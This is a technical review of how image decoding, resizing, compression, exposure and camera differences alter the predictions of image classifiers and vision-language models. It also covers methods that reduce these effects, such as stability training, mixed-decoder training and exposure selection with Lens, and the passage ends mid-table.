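Much of the accuracy lost to resizing comes from training a model with one resizing method and running it with another. Neither Pillow's nor OpenCV's bilinear method is clearly better. A ResNet-50 trained with Pillow's version classified 76.57% of pictures correctly when they were resized the same way and 75.35% when they were resized with OpenCV's version. A model trained with OpenCV's version scored 76.68% with that version and 75.84% with Pillow's. Even nearest-neighbour resizing, which discards most of the picture, gave 75.99% when the model was also trained with it.

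Changing libraries doesn't always change the pixels much. A model trained with Pillow's decoder had almost exactly the same accuracy with OpenCV's decoder, but lost 1.12 points with FFmpeg's.

### Small losses can hide more changed answers

*SysNoise* reports only accuracy, so its results don't show how many answers changed. Decoding differences lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.98 points, a net loss of about 490 correct answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. If 1,490 correct answers became wrong and 1,000 wrong answers became correct, the net loss would be the same, but instability would be about 5%.

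For MobileNetV2, the decoding loss implies an instability of at least 1.39%, more than twice the 0.64% in the phone test. This difference may be because the libraries' decoders differ more than the phones' do, or because the Caltech101 pictures were easier to classify.

Small changes can also add up. When *SysNoise* combined all the mismatches it tested for classification, ResNet-50 lost 3.95 points of accuracy. Those mismatches included INT8 arithmetic and a different way of handling borders in one kind of layer, so image preparation caused only part of the loss.

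### Finding preprocessing faults

Some apps have a plain mistake in their preprocessing, which can do far more damage than a different decoder. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXray*, tested common mistakes by running image classifiers on Pixel phones. Each of these faults lowered accuracy by the following amounts, apparently in percentage points:

- A different resizing method: 1–3%
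- Red and blue channels swapped: 7–19%
- Input values from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to 1: up to 20%
- A picture turned by 90 degrees: 21–39%

Any of these mistakes can occur without an error message. If the value range is wrong, for example, the model receives a washed-out picture but still gets many answers right, so the developer may blame the model or the camera for the errors.

ML-EXray, the tool that Qiu and colleagues built, finds such faults by comparing the app with a reference pipeline, a version of the same process that the developer knows is correct:

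1. The developer adds a few lines of code to the app, which then logs the prepared picture, the model's output and, when needed, the output of each layer.
2. The tool runs the same pictures through the reference pipeline on another computer and records the same information.
3. It compares the accuracy of the two versions. If the app does worse, it compares their layers one by one.
4. It runs short tests, called assertions, for particular mistakes.

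For each layer, the tool measures the typical difference between the two logs relative to the range of the layer's output:

error = √(mean squared difference) ÷ (largest output − smallest output)

If the error is already large at the model's input, the fault is in the preprocessing. An assertion can then swap the red and blue channels in the app's picture and compare again. If the pictures now match, the app had the channels in the wrong order. If the error first jumps at a later layer, the fault is in the model's code. In a quantised MobileNetV2, the error jumped at the second layer, which led the researchers to a bug in TensorFlow Lite's optimised code for that type of layer.

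Logging adds at most 3 milliseconds per frame while the app runs, although recording every layer takes much longer. The method depends on a correct reference pipeline, which app developers often don't have. It also starts by comparing accuracy, so it could miss a fault that changes individual answers but leaves the total number of correct ones the same. Comparing the preprocessed images even when accuracy looks normal would catch this.

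Recent work shows that preprocessing mismatch is still a problem. In Shin's tests, changing how the software resized and cropped pictures lowered accuracy by 1.07 points, about nine times the loss from quantising the model. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on automating deployment to Qualcomm chips, warns that conversion tools may rearrange a model's input in a way that breaks the original preprocessing. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) recommends keeping the preprocessing settings under the same version number as the model.

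*How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) explains that some vision-language models, which process images and text together, divide a picture into tiles and choose the number of tiles based on its resolution and shape. Two phones that deliver slightly different frame sizes could therefore give the same model different numbers of tiles, even if both apps follow the training procedure exactly.

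## Are large pretrained models less sensitive to the camera and the file?

Large pretrained models often lose less accuracy than small classifiers when the camera or the file changes, but their answers still change. Larger models aren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones, and the training method seems to matter at least as much as the number of weights. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the exposure of the pictures in a set of science questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 91.8% of the questions correctly with the original pictures, but changes in exposure altered its answer to 21.7% of them.

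### Why size and broad training should help

A web collection of hundreds of millions of pictures includes photographs from thousands of cameras, saved at many quality levels. Training on such a collection may make a model less sensitive to these differences. Some results fit this idea. DINOv2-g kept far more of its accuracy under auto exposure than ResNet-50 did, and larger versions of a network usually lost less accuracy when the decoder changed.

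*LCLA* (2026) compared visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector of numbers, in a system that uses a camera to navigate rooms. With the camera lowered by 20 cm, the system reached its goal in 56.4% of runs with the CLIP encoder, 65.4% with SigLIP and 79.7% with SigLIP2, the last two being newer encoders. This is only indirect evidence about devices, because lowering the camera changes what is in view as well as the pixel values.

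Broad training can make a model less sensitive to the camera, but doesn't guarantee it. Signs of an old compact camera might help CLIP match a picture with its caption. CLIP lost much of its accuracy in the auto-exposure tests by Im and colleagues.

### Reading JPEG settings from an encoder's output

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested what 47 encoders retain about the camera and the file. The encoders had between 21 million and 1.1 billion weights and fell into three groups:

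- 24 vision-language encoders, such as CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions
- 12 self-supervised encoders, such as DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone
- 11 supervised encoders, such as ResNet-50, which learned from pictures with category labels

The researchers saved each ImageNet training picture with one of six JPEG settings, chosen at random. The settings combined a quality of 75, 85 or 95 with colour subsampling on or off. A fixed encoder then turned each picture into a vector z, and a linear classifier predicted the setting from z alone. The classifier computes a score, w_k · z + b_k, for each setting k and picks the highest. Because it is linear, it succeeds only if the JPEG setting shifts the encoder's output in a consistent direction.

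With the best vision-language encoders, a classifier identified an image's compression quality more than 80% of the time, while guessing would give 17%. Most people would struggle to tell a quality of 85 from 95 by eye. The classifier also exceeded 80% for the amount of sharpening and for whether the researchers had halved or doubled the image's size, where guessing would give 33%. The resizing method was harder to identify, and self-supervised encoders generally revealed the least about these settings.

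### Recognising the camera from the edge of a picture

To test for traces of the camera, Ramos and colleagues downloaded 356,459 Flickr photographs from January 2000 to August 2024, along with the camera details stored in the files. They included at most 10 photographs per person per month and split the data so that no photographer had pictures in both the training set and the test set.

A classifier could score well on this test by recognising the subject instead of the camera. For example, if people usually photograph birds with long lenses, it could infer the focal length from the bird. The researchers therefore masked the middle 95% of each picture, after checking that the encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet objects with that much hidden. On a 224-pixel picture, masking 95% of the area leaves a frame about three pixels wide.

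From that frame, the classifier identified the camera maker more than 20% of the time with every vision-language encoder, and more than 30% of the time with some. Guessing among the nine makers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was below 20% with some supervised encoders, and no higher than 30% with any self-supervised encoder.

These accuracies are clearly better than chance but far too low to identify a camera reliably. The trace could come from the lens, the sensor, the compression, the sharpening or the software that the photographer used afterwards. Signs of a photograph's age could also help the classifier, because camera makers' popularity changed over those 24 years.

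### When the file settings compete with the subject

A trace in the vector does no harm if later stages don't use it. To test whether it affects recognition, Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a picture the label of the training pictures with the most similar vectors. For ImageNet, they used the 10 nearest pictures.

Suppose the test picture shows a bottle. The most similar bottle in the training set has a similarity of 0.80 and the most similar vase 0.77, and sharing the test picture's JPEG setting adds 0.05. These invented numbers show what happens in four of the arrangements that the researchers tested:

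| Training pictures with the test picture's JPEG setting | Bottle | Vase | Nearest picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.85 | 0.82 | bottle |
| None of them | 0.80 | 0.77 | bottle |
| Only those of the right class | 0.85 | 0.77 | bottle, by a wider gap |
| Only those of the wrong classes | 0.80 | 0.82 | vase |

In the real experiment, accuracy was usually only slightly lower when every training picture had a different setting from the test picture. It changed much more when the setting agreed or conflicted with the class. Ordinary robustness tests use the first arrangement, so they can miss this larger effect. JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing, while the resizing method hardly mattered. Vision-language encoders were again the most sensitive.

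The last two rows are extreme cases, because the researchers had to prepare a separate training set for each test picture. But a photo album can come close to the last row. If someone searches the album using a picture of an object taken with a new phone, the right photograph may come from an old camera while most of the wrong ones come from the new phone.

### Pairs of photographs from two cameras

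Ramos and colleagues tested this with 730 pairs of real photographs. Each pair shows the same object or scene from the same angle, taken once with a smartphone released in 2018 or later and once with an older device, usually a compact camera. The photographers used automatic exposure and white balance and no flash. According to the paper's camera counts, the older device in 10 pairs was a 2013 Motorola phone.

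An encoder was given a query photograph and had to find its partner, taken with the other type of camera, among a set of wrong answers. Recall@1 is the share of searches in which the partner comes first. In one version of the test, the wrong answers also came from the other type of camera. In the second, they came from the same type of camera as the query.

Recall was lower in the second version for every encoder, and the gap was largest for vision-language encoders. Recall could fall from nearly 1 to below 0.85, so a different object or scene ranked first in more than 15% of searches. The two versions used the same photographs and differed only in the camera type of the wrong answers.

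The cameras in a pair often differed in age by many years, and one of the compact cameras dates from 2004. An encoder should produce more similar outputs for photographs from two current phones, so the drop isn't an estimate of the effect of replacing one phone with another. It is most relevant to apps that compare a new photograph with stored ones, such as visual search, because a classifier with fixed categories has no stored photographs that could be ranked above the right answer.

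### Why vision-language encoders keep these traces

Ramos and colleagues suspect that weak augmentation makes CLIP-style models more sensitive to how a picture was taken and processed. Augmentation means randomly altering pictures during training. Self-supervised training typically shows a network heavily altered copies of the same picture and rewards it for giving similar outputs, so the network benefits from ignoring colour shifts and blur. CLIP-style training alters its pictures much less.

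To test this explanation, the researchers trained a vision-language encoder on the YFCC15M collection with and without random colour changes, conversion to grey and blur. They did this both from scratch and starting from an encoder already trained on a much larger collection. In both cases, the alterations made the file settings much harder to recover and greatly reduced the settings' influence on the nearest-neighbour classifier. They also weakened traces of the camera, but less strongly and less consistently, perhaps because colour changes and blur don't imitate a particular lens or sensor.

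This is good evidence that augmentation matters, because the researchers changed it while keeping the encoder type and the training pictures the same. Augmentation can't be the whole explanation, though, because SigLIP was trained without heavy augmentation and still retains less information about JPEG settings than some other vision-language encoders.

Model size explains the differences less well. In one CLIP encoder with 304 million weights, 70.0% of a photograph's 10 nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). In a larger supervised encoder, with 632 million weights, the figure was 53.1%, close to the 50% expected by chance if the two types were equally common.

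### Small exposure changes, different answers

Many vision-language models first process the picture with such an encoder. DeepSeek-VL2 and LLaVA-OneVision, for example, use SigLIP. A language model then writes an answer from the encoder's output, and could in principle correct for a change in the picture.

Jung and colleagues tested four models on M3CoT, a set of multi-step reasoning questions about pictures. They brightened or darkened the pictures by 0.45 to 0.65 stops, which multiplies or divides the light by roughly 1.4 to 1.6. The last column below gives the minimum share of questions that went from a right answer to a wrong one, calculated from the other two columns and valid if both cover the same questions. Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong on only 8.2% of the original questions, so its minimum is 13.5% of all questions.

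| Model | Right on original pictures | Answer changed | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% | 9.6% | at least 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.8% | 21.7% | at least 13.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.3% | 47.6% | at least 15.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 47.8% | 62.4% | at least 10.2% |

The two commercial models were much more stable than the two smaller open ones, which supports the view that size and better training help. But Claude Opus 4.8 changed its answer more than twice as often as GPT-5.5, even though their accuracies differ by only 1.4 points, so large models with similar accuracy can also differ in stability.

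The rates appear to count a question if any of several exposure changes altered the answer, so they don't measure the chance that a single altered photograph would change it. When building their test set with the two open models, the researchers tried up to 15 altered versions of a picture to find one that changed the answer. If each version had an independent 4% chance of doing so, 15 tries would succeed for about 46% of questions. Commercial models can also answer differently when given the same picture twice, so some of the changes may have nothing to do with exposure.

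White balance and JPEG compression also changed answers. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the search varied exposure, white balance and double JPEG compression, and in 49% of attempts it found both a version of the image that changed the answer and one that didn't. For questions about robot scenes, where it varied exposure, lens smudges and motion blur, it succeeded in 21% of attempts. The robot questions may need fewer steps of reasoning or leave the model with larger margins.

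Small margins can affect a long answer at more points than a classifier's single choice, because a vision-language model chooses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice affects the next. In one example, the model's answers for two exposures of the same scene began with identical text, until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. The answers ended with different predictions of what the robot would do next.

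In answers that changed, Jung and colleagues measured the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, both at such points of divergence and in the rest of the text. The margin was below 0.3 at 93.0% of the 2,775 points where the texts diverged, but at only 11.7% of the 88,071 other points. The texts therefore diverged at about one in five of the points with a margin below 0.3 and at about one in 400 of the points with a larger margin.

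### Comparing sizes within a family

Commercial models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) compared open models from the same families on 869 multiple-choice questions about pictures. It altered each picture in 133 ways, including noise, blur, compression, resizing and changes in brightness. The average drops below are the product of two of its published measures.

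| Model | Accuracy on originals | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 points | 26.3 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 2.5 points | 30.2 points |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 points | 29.4 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 points | 30.5 points |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 3.3 points | 31.7 points |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 2.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 2.4 points | 33.1 points |
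| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 points | 33.9 points |

The numbers in the names give the size in billions of weights. The largest model in each family had the smallest average drop, but the advantage was small, and the 4-billion Qwen model had a smaller one than the 14-billion InternVL model. Size had no consistent effect on the largest drop. On a harder set of 532 questions, the 30-billion Qwen model lost about 2 points on average, while the 4-billion version lost nothing. The smaller model also benefited much less from the pictures, so it had less to lose.

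The kind of change mattered more than how bad the picture looked. Severe darkening lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, while a mild glass blur, which distorts fine detail, lowered them by 8.1. Resampling and geometric distortion caused the largest losses. A phone app that resizes pictures badly could therefore hurt these models' performance more than one that makes pictures too dark.

### How much compression changes the answers

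Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, measured how much they could compress a picture before a model reported a difference from the original. They then compressed pictures from MME, a general benchmark, to about that level and counted how many responses changed. The averages below cover all 14 MME question types.

| Model | JPEG quality | Average share of responses changed |
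|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57 | 0% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55 | 11.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 16 | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 | 13.7% |

Chen and colleagues give 16% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over the 12 types of question where any response changed. A quality of 3 is far below what a phone would normally use. The difference between InternVL2.5-78B and LLaVA-OneVision-72B is more surprising because the models are about the same size, yet many more of InternVL's responses changed at a much milder setting.

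At a quality of 60, only InternVL's responses changed, and only for questions about artworks (by 2.7%) and celebrities (by 5.3%). The rounding steps at a quality of 55 are only about an eighth larger, so it is unclear why the results there should be so much worse.

The Qwen result also shows that an app can't rely on asking such a model whether a picture is good enough. Qwen2.5-VL-7B typically reported no difference until the quality was down to about 3, yet compression at that level changed many of its responses.

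Compression can change which model looks best even when it changes few answers. Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with JPEG quality set to 70, 80, 90 or the default. When the models had to decide which of two marked points was closer to the camera, changing only the JPEG quality reordered the ranking considerably. On MME, the same changes swapped the order of models only once.

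The order of the depth ranking could easily change because the models' scores were close and the test was small. All the published scores are multiples of 1/85, which suggests the test had 85 questions. With the default marker, Gemini 2.5 Pro was joint second with 77.65% and GPT-4.1 was sixth with 75.29%, a difference of two answers. The finding is a good reason to fix the JPEG setting when comparing models, but it doesn't mean that compression greatly reduced their ability to judge depth.

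### Lost detail in larger models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested nine open models of 1 to 32 billion weights on more than a million compressed pictures. Models that did better on the originals mostly did better on the compressed versions too. But among InternVL3 models with 1, 2 and 8 billion weights, the larger ones didn't consistently lose less performance to compression.

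The encoder of a Qwen2.5-VL model was retrained on compressed pictures to separate the effect of unfamiliar compression errors from that of lost detail. On questions about whether an object was present, heavy JPEG compression had lowered the model's score from 86.21 to 49.92, and retraining raised it to 79.40, recovering 81% of the loss. On a broader test of understanding, compression had lowered the score from 73.81 to 60.56, and retraining raised it only to 64.31, recovering 28% of the loss. The information needed for the second test may have been missing from the compressed files, in which case a larger model couldn't recover it either.

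Most of these pictures were compressed much more heavily than an ordinary phone photograph. The models performed especially poorly below 0.1 bits per pixel, so the size of the losses doesn't apply to normal camera settings.

### Colours measured by a tool

Some models can now call software tools to examine a picture, which exposes them to file errors in a new way. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave Gemini Flash models a tool that reads the colour at a chosen point and asked them to judge optical illusions, including ones where two identical patches look different.

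JPEG colour subsampling can shift the average colour of a patch by several steps. The tool then returned different colour values for patches that were originally identical, and the model could conclude that the colours really differed. Compression also left grey fringes between coloured areas, which the model mistook for lines. Wang and Wang don't report how often either error happened, so their results don't show how large the risk is for apps that compare colours.

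### Models on the phone and on a server

The results for GPT, Claude and Gemini apply to phone apps that send pictures to a server, not to edge inference. The experiment with paired photographs is closer to on-device use, because it used pictures from real phones and some of the encoders are small enough to run on a phone. But it compared phones mainly with old cameras.

The tests of open models with about 4 billion weights provide some evidence about phones, because models of that size are candidates to run on them. But the researchers altered the pictures in software and didn't run the models on phones. No test published in 2026 seems to have given an on-device vision-language model photographs of the same scenes taken with several current phones.

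A phone may also need a reduced version of the model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-3B needed 9.47 GB of graphics memory to process a pair of small pictures, while SmolVLM-256M needed 2.02 GB. Quantisation saves memory, but it can change answers even when the pixels are identical, as it did for MobileNetV2 on the Raspberry Pis. So a vision-language model that gives stable answers at full precision on a server needs testing again in the version that runs on the phone.

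## What reduces changes caused by the device?

Developers can train a model to ignore differences between devices or let the model influence how the camera takes the picture. Cidon and colleagues trained a model on pairs of photographs from two phones, which lowered the instability between the phones from 7.22% to 3.91%. Baek and colleagues left their models unchanged and photographed each picture at several exposures. Using the exposure that made the model most confident raised average accuracy on photographs of a screen from 59.8% to 85.6%. Some methods work only under narrow conditions, and one popular way of adapting models makes small differences between devices worse.

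### Training on two versions of each photograph

The obvious remedy is to train on photographs from every phone that might run the app. But thousands of phone models exist and new ones keep appearing, so no developer can collect photographs from them all. Cidon and colleagues instead adapted stability training, an existing method for making models less sensitive to noise. It gives the model each training photograph x together with a second version, x′, and minimises:

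L = L₀ + αL_s

L₀ is the usual classification loss, which is large when the model gives the right label a low probability. L_s is the stability loss, which is large when the model treats x and x′ differently, and α sets its weight. A model could reduce L_s to zero by giving every picture the same answer, but L₀ would then be large.

The researchers tried two forms of the stability loss:

- Relative entropy compares the probabilities that the model gives to each label y: L_s = Σ P(y|x) ln(P(y|x) / P(y|x′)).
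- Embedding distance compares the vectors that enter the model's last layer: L_s = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖, the straight-line distance between them.

Neither form of stability training directly counts changed labels. Suppose the model gives "water bottle" 52% and "bubble" 48% for one photograph in a pair, and the reverse for the other. The label changes, but the relative entropy is only about 0.003. If "water bottle" falls from 90% to 50%, the relative entropy is about 0.37. Stability training therefore penalizes large changes in probability most, although for most unstable photographs the top two labels have similar probabilities.

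Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNetV2 (trained it further) on the Samsung photographs from their five-phone experiment. They then measured instability between the Samsung and the iPhone.

| Second version of each Samsung photograph | Instability with embedding distance | Instability with relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.22% | 6.62% |
| Same photograph with random pixel noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
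| Same photograph with random distortions | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| One of ten iPhone photographs from the same class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| iPhone photograph of the same displayed image | 3.91% | 6.32% |

The random distortions changed hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality to imitate the processing in different phones. They required no iPhone photographs. The two results for ordinary fine-tuning differ even though neither model used a stability loss, probably because the model in the first column had an extra layer.

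The ranking of the better methods isn't reliable. Every figure in the table corresponds to a whole number of images out of 332, which suggests that the test set had 332 images. If so, 7.22% is 24 unstable images, 3.91% is 13 and 4.22% is 14, and using every iPhone photograph left only one fewer unstable image than using ten per class. The researchers also searched for the best value of α for each method, and they don't say whether that search used the test photographs.

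Stability training also slightly improved accuracy, so the model didn't become more stable simply by being wrong more consistently. But the researchers didn't test a third phone, and the versions trained with iPhone photographs may have learned to handle that particular iPhone. The version trained with random distortions didn't use iPhone photographs, so its 4.52% is probably a better guide to what to expect on a new phone.

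### Where the 75% comes from

Cidon and colleagues claim a 75% reduction in instability, but the fall from 7.22% to 3.91% is a reduction of only 46%. The 75% seems to be measured from the 14% to 17% instability across all five phones. A fall from 15% to 3.91%, for example, is a 74% reduction.

That comparison goes from five phones to two, which lowers instability even if the model stays the same, and it also includes the benefit of ordinary fine-tuning. Before any fine-tuning, instability for an average pair of the five phones was between 6% and 10%, so a fall to 3.91% is a reduction of between 35% and 61%. The 46% figure is the best measure of what the stability loss itself added.

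### Accepting any of the top three labels

An app can also show the three most likely labels and let the user choose. When Cidon and colleagues counted a classification as correct if the right label was among the top three, accuracy and instability both improved by about 30%. If that is a relative improvement, instability across the five phones would fall from about 15% to about 10.5%.

Counting an answer as correct when the right label is among the model's top three reduces changes between devices, because a small change in the scores often just swaps the top two labels. If "water bottle" and "bubble" change places, both are still in the top three. Some photographs remain unstable because the right label is close to the cutoff between third and fourth place.

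This suits a visual search app, where the user can recognise the right result, but not an app that has to act on one answer. For example, if an app reads a medical test strip as negative, low or high, a list of three answers covers every possible result, so it is no use to the user.

### Random colours and tones

*HeteroSwitch*, the method that Kim and colleagues developed for federated learning, makes the colour and tone of training pictures less predictable. It multiplies the red, green and blue channels by three random numbers and then raises each pixel value x to a random power:

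(R′, G′, B′) = (r₁R, r₂G, r₃B)

x′ = x^γ

The numbers r₁, r₂, r₃ and γ all lie between 1 − d and 1 + d, where d sets the strength of the changes. With d = 0.3, the random power γ alone can move a mid-grey value of 0.5 to between about 0.41 and 0.62.

The method also averages the model's weights after every batch of training pictures. The average depends less on the last few pictures than the final weights do.

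HeteroSwitch applies the random changes only on phones whose photographs the shared model already handles well. Before training the model, each phone measures the model's loss on its own photographs, and it applies the changes if that loss is below the running average from earlier rounds. Otherwise it uses the photographs as they are. A phone that applied the changes sends back the averaged weights if its training loss is also below the running average.

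| Training method | Average accuracy | Variance across phones | Worst accuracy in the new-phone test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated training | 64.01% | 8.63 | 61.17% |
| Random colour and tone changes | 66.81% | 2.58 | 63.83% |
| Random changes and weight averaging | 66.29% | 2.74 | 64.50% |
| HeteroSwitch | 67.38% | 1.77 | 64.71% |

HeteroSwitch reduced the variance in accuracy across phones by 79.5%, so the standard deviation fell from about 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points. Random colour and tone changes alone produced 88% of the reduction in variance. A developer who trains a model on a server could use these changes without the rest of HeteroSwitch.

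The improvement was much smaller on FLAIR, a collection of photographs that users took with more than a thousand types of device. Variance fell by only 6.3%, from 265.79 to 249.02, and average precision hardly changed. Unlike in the nine-phone collection, the subjects in FLAIR also differed between devices, and changing colours during training can't remove differences in how difficult those subjects are. Camera differences may therefore explain only a small part of the variance in FLAIR.

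A model whose accuracy varies less between phones isn't always more accurate. With ordinary training, SqueezeNet was right 8.33% of the time on every phone, no better than guessing, so its variance was zero. HeteroSwitch raised its average accuracy to 31.86% and its variance to 1.70. For ShuffleNet, another small network, HeteroSwitch reduced variance from 10.92 to 4.24 but also lowered average accuracy from 67.09% to 64.76%. Kim and colleagues didn't measure instability.

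### Real photographs in training

Altering training pictures with software is easy, but it may not imitate a badly exposed photograph well. Baek and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning ResNet-50 on different kinds of pictures. In some versions, they replaced half of the ordinary pictures with photographs of a screen taken at many camera settings, leaving out any that were too distorted to recognise.

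The tests also included two strong forms of digital alteration. AugMix blends several altered copies of a picture, and DeepAugment passes pictures through an image-processing network with altered weights. The table compares accuracy on the ImageNet-ES photographs of a screen with accuracy on ImageNet-C, a test set of pictures with noise, blur and other changes added in software.

| Training pictures | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-C | Original pictures |
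|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, cropped and flipped | 49.6% | 51.0% | 85.8% |
| With basic colour changes | 50.4% | 51.7% | 85.8% |
| With basic changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 49.1% | 57.4% | 85.5% |
| With real photographs | 55.8% | 51.8% | 86.0% |
| With real photographs and all digital changes | 53.7% | 57.9% | 84.0% |

Training with strong digital changes to images helped models handle digital damage but not real exposure problems. Training with real photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 6.2 percentage points without reducing it on the original pictures.

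The training and test photographs showed different pictures, but the researchers used the same camera, television and room for both. The model could have learned to handle that setup rather than unusual exposures in general. A test with a second camera would show how much of the improvement carries over.

Digital changes to training images may also help more when training is longer. A published ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, DeepAugment and a larger training set scored 61.4% across the manual settings, while the standard version scored 50.2%. The extra training data could explain some of that gap.

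### Mixing decoders and resizing methods

Differences between decoders are easier to reproduce in training because a developer can run the actual decoders. *SysNoise* describes mix training, which picks a decoder or resizing method at random each time it loads a training picture. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy with each decoder.

| Decoder in training | Pillow in testing | OpenCV in testing | FFmpeg in testing |
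|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow | 76.43% | 76.43% | 75.31% |
| OpenCV | 76.51% | 76.51% | 75.37% |
| FFmpeg | 75.73% | 75.66% | 76.32% |
| Random choice of the three | 76.53% | 76.52% | 76.41% |

The standard deviation across decoders fell from 0.645 points with Pillow training to 0.065 with mixed training. The model with mixed training also did at least as well with each decoder as a model trained for that decoder alone.

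Training on a mix of six resizing methods was almost as successful. A model trained with only Pillow's bilinear method scored between 72.09% and 76.57%, depending on the resizing method used in the test. The model trained on the mix scored between 75.79% and 76.44%. These tests used only decoders and resizing methods included in the mixed training, so they don't show how the model would handle unfamiliar ones. A developer who can bundle the same decoder and resizing code with every copy of the app can avoid these differences without retraining.

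General-purpose training methods were less reliable. Some strong digital changes to the training images reduced the loss from switching decoders but didn't help with resizing. Adversarial training, which teaches a model with deliberately misleading images, often increased both losses.

### When adapting the model backfires

Test-time adaptation changes a model after it has left the developer, using new pictures without labels. TENT, a well-known method, adjusts the normalisation layers so as to lower the entropy of the model's predictions:

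H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Here p_k is the probability the model gives category k. Entropy is high when the model spreads probability evenly across categories and zero when it gives one category 100%. TENT therefore makes the model more confident, but it has no labels to check whether the answer is right.

*SysNoise* tested TENT on ten classifiers. With TENT, all ten lost more accuracy on average when the decoder or resizing method changed. The table gives these losses in percentage points.

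| Classifier | Decoder loss without TENT | Decoder loss with TENT | Resizing loss without TENT | Resizing loss with TENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 0.41 | 5.03 | 4.02 | 4.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1.39 | 5.58 | 1.48 | 2.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 4.81 | 0.75 | 4.67 |
| ViT-Base | 0.61 | 1.71 | 0.43 | 1.07 |
| Swin-Base | 0.11 | 5.98 | 0.21 | 3.43 |

TENT did help in the worst cases, reducing MCUNet's largest resizing loss from 9.31 to 6.22 points. This fits the explanation in *SysNoise* that decoder and resizing differences are usually too small for TENT to correct, so its adjustments do more harm than good.

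The figures may also include harm unrelated to the decoder. The losses with TENT appear to be measured from the accuracy of the unadapted model, so if TENT lowers accuracy even on pictures prepared in the usual way, every loss in the table includes that drop.

Larger differences don't guarantee that TENT will improve accuracy, either. When Baek and colleagues applied it to auto-exposure photographs, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 32.0% on photographs of the screen but rose from 13.1% to 16.0% on photographs of the prints.

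### Choosing the exposure that suits the model

No change to the model can recover print that the camera has recorded as solid white. *Lens*, which Baek and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, changes the photograph instead:

1. The camera photographs the scene at several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture.
2. The model classifies all the photographs.
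3. Lens records the model's confidence in each one, which is the highest softmax probability.
4. It keeps the photograph with the highest confidence and returns its label.

Lens chooses the setting p that maximises max_k softmax(f(x_p))_k, the model's confidence in its top class, where x_p is the photograph taken at that setting. It needs no labels or retraining, and it can choose different settings for different models, even when the scene is the same.

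Baek and colleagues tested it on their datasets ImageNet-ES, which contains photographs of a screen, and ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains photographs of prints. The table gives average accuracy over twelve models.

| Way of choosing the exposure | Screen | Prints |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| One fixed setting for all models and both datasets | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
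| Ideal setting for each picture and model | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Across individual models, Lens beat auto exposure and the average manual setting by 8.71 to 47.58 percentage points. The largest gain seems to be over the average manual setting, for DINOv2-g on the prints. The largest gain over auto exposure was ResNet-50's rise from 32.1% to 78.6% on the screen.

The fixed setting in the table is a weak baseline for the screen because it also had to work for the much dimmer prints. In the 2024 study, Baek and colleagues looked for the best single setting for each model on the screen alone. Each model's setting beat Lens for all eleven models that appear in both studies, by 0.9 to 4.2 points. ResNet-50, for example, scored 80.1% with its best fixed setting and 78.6% with Lens.

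The researchers found those settings by checking the test labels, which an app can't do. But a factory with steady lighting could photograph some labelled objects once and use the best setting from then on. Lens should be more useful where the lighting and subjects keep changing.

*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) examines whether conclusions about Lens depend on how researchers collected the photographs. It makes the comparison stricter by choosing the best fixed setting separately for each collection method, and it includes a pilot test with real objects.

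### How fast is Lens?

Baek and colleagues report that taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds, and that the 18 with the fastest shutter speeds require only 0.16 seconds. Both figures match the sum of the exposure times:

9 × 1/4 + 9 × 1/60 + 9 × 1/1,000 ≈ 2.41 seconds

9 × 1/60 + 9 × 1/1,000 ≈ 0.16 seconds

They therefore seem to leave out the time a camera needs to change settings and read each picture from the sensor. The actual delay would be longer, especially on a camera that can't change settings from one frame to the next.

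The fast version worked well on the bright screen but not on the prints:

| Model and photographs | All 27 settings | 18 fastest settings |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, screen | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0, screen | 77.8% | 78.6% |
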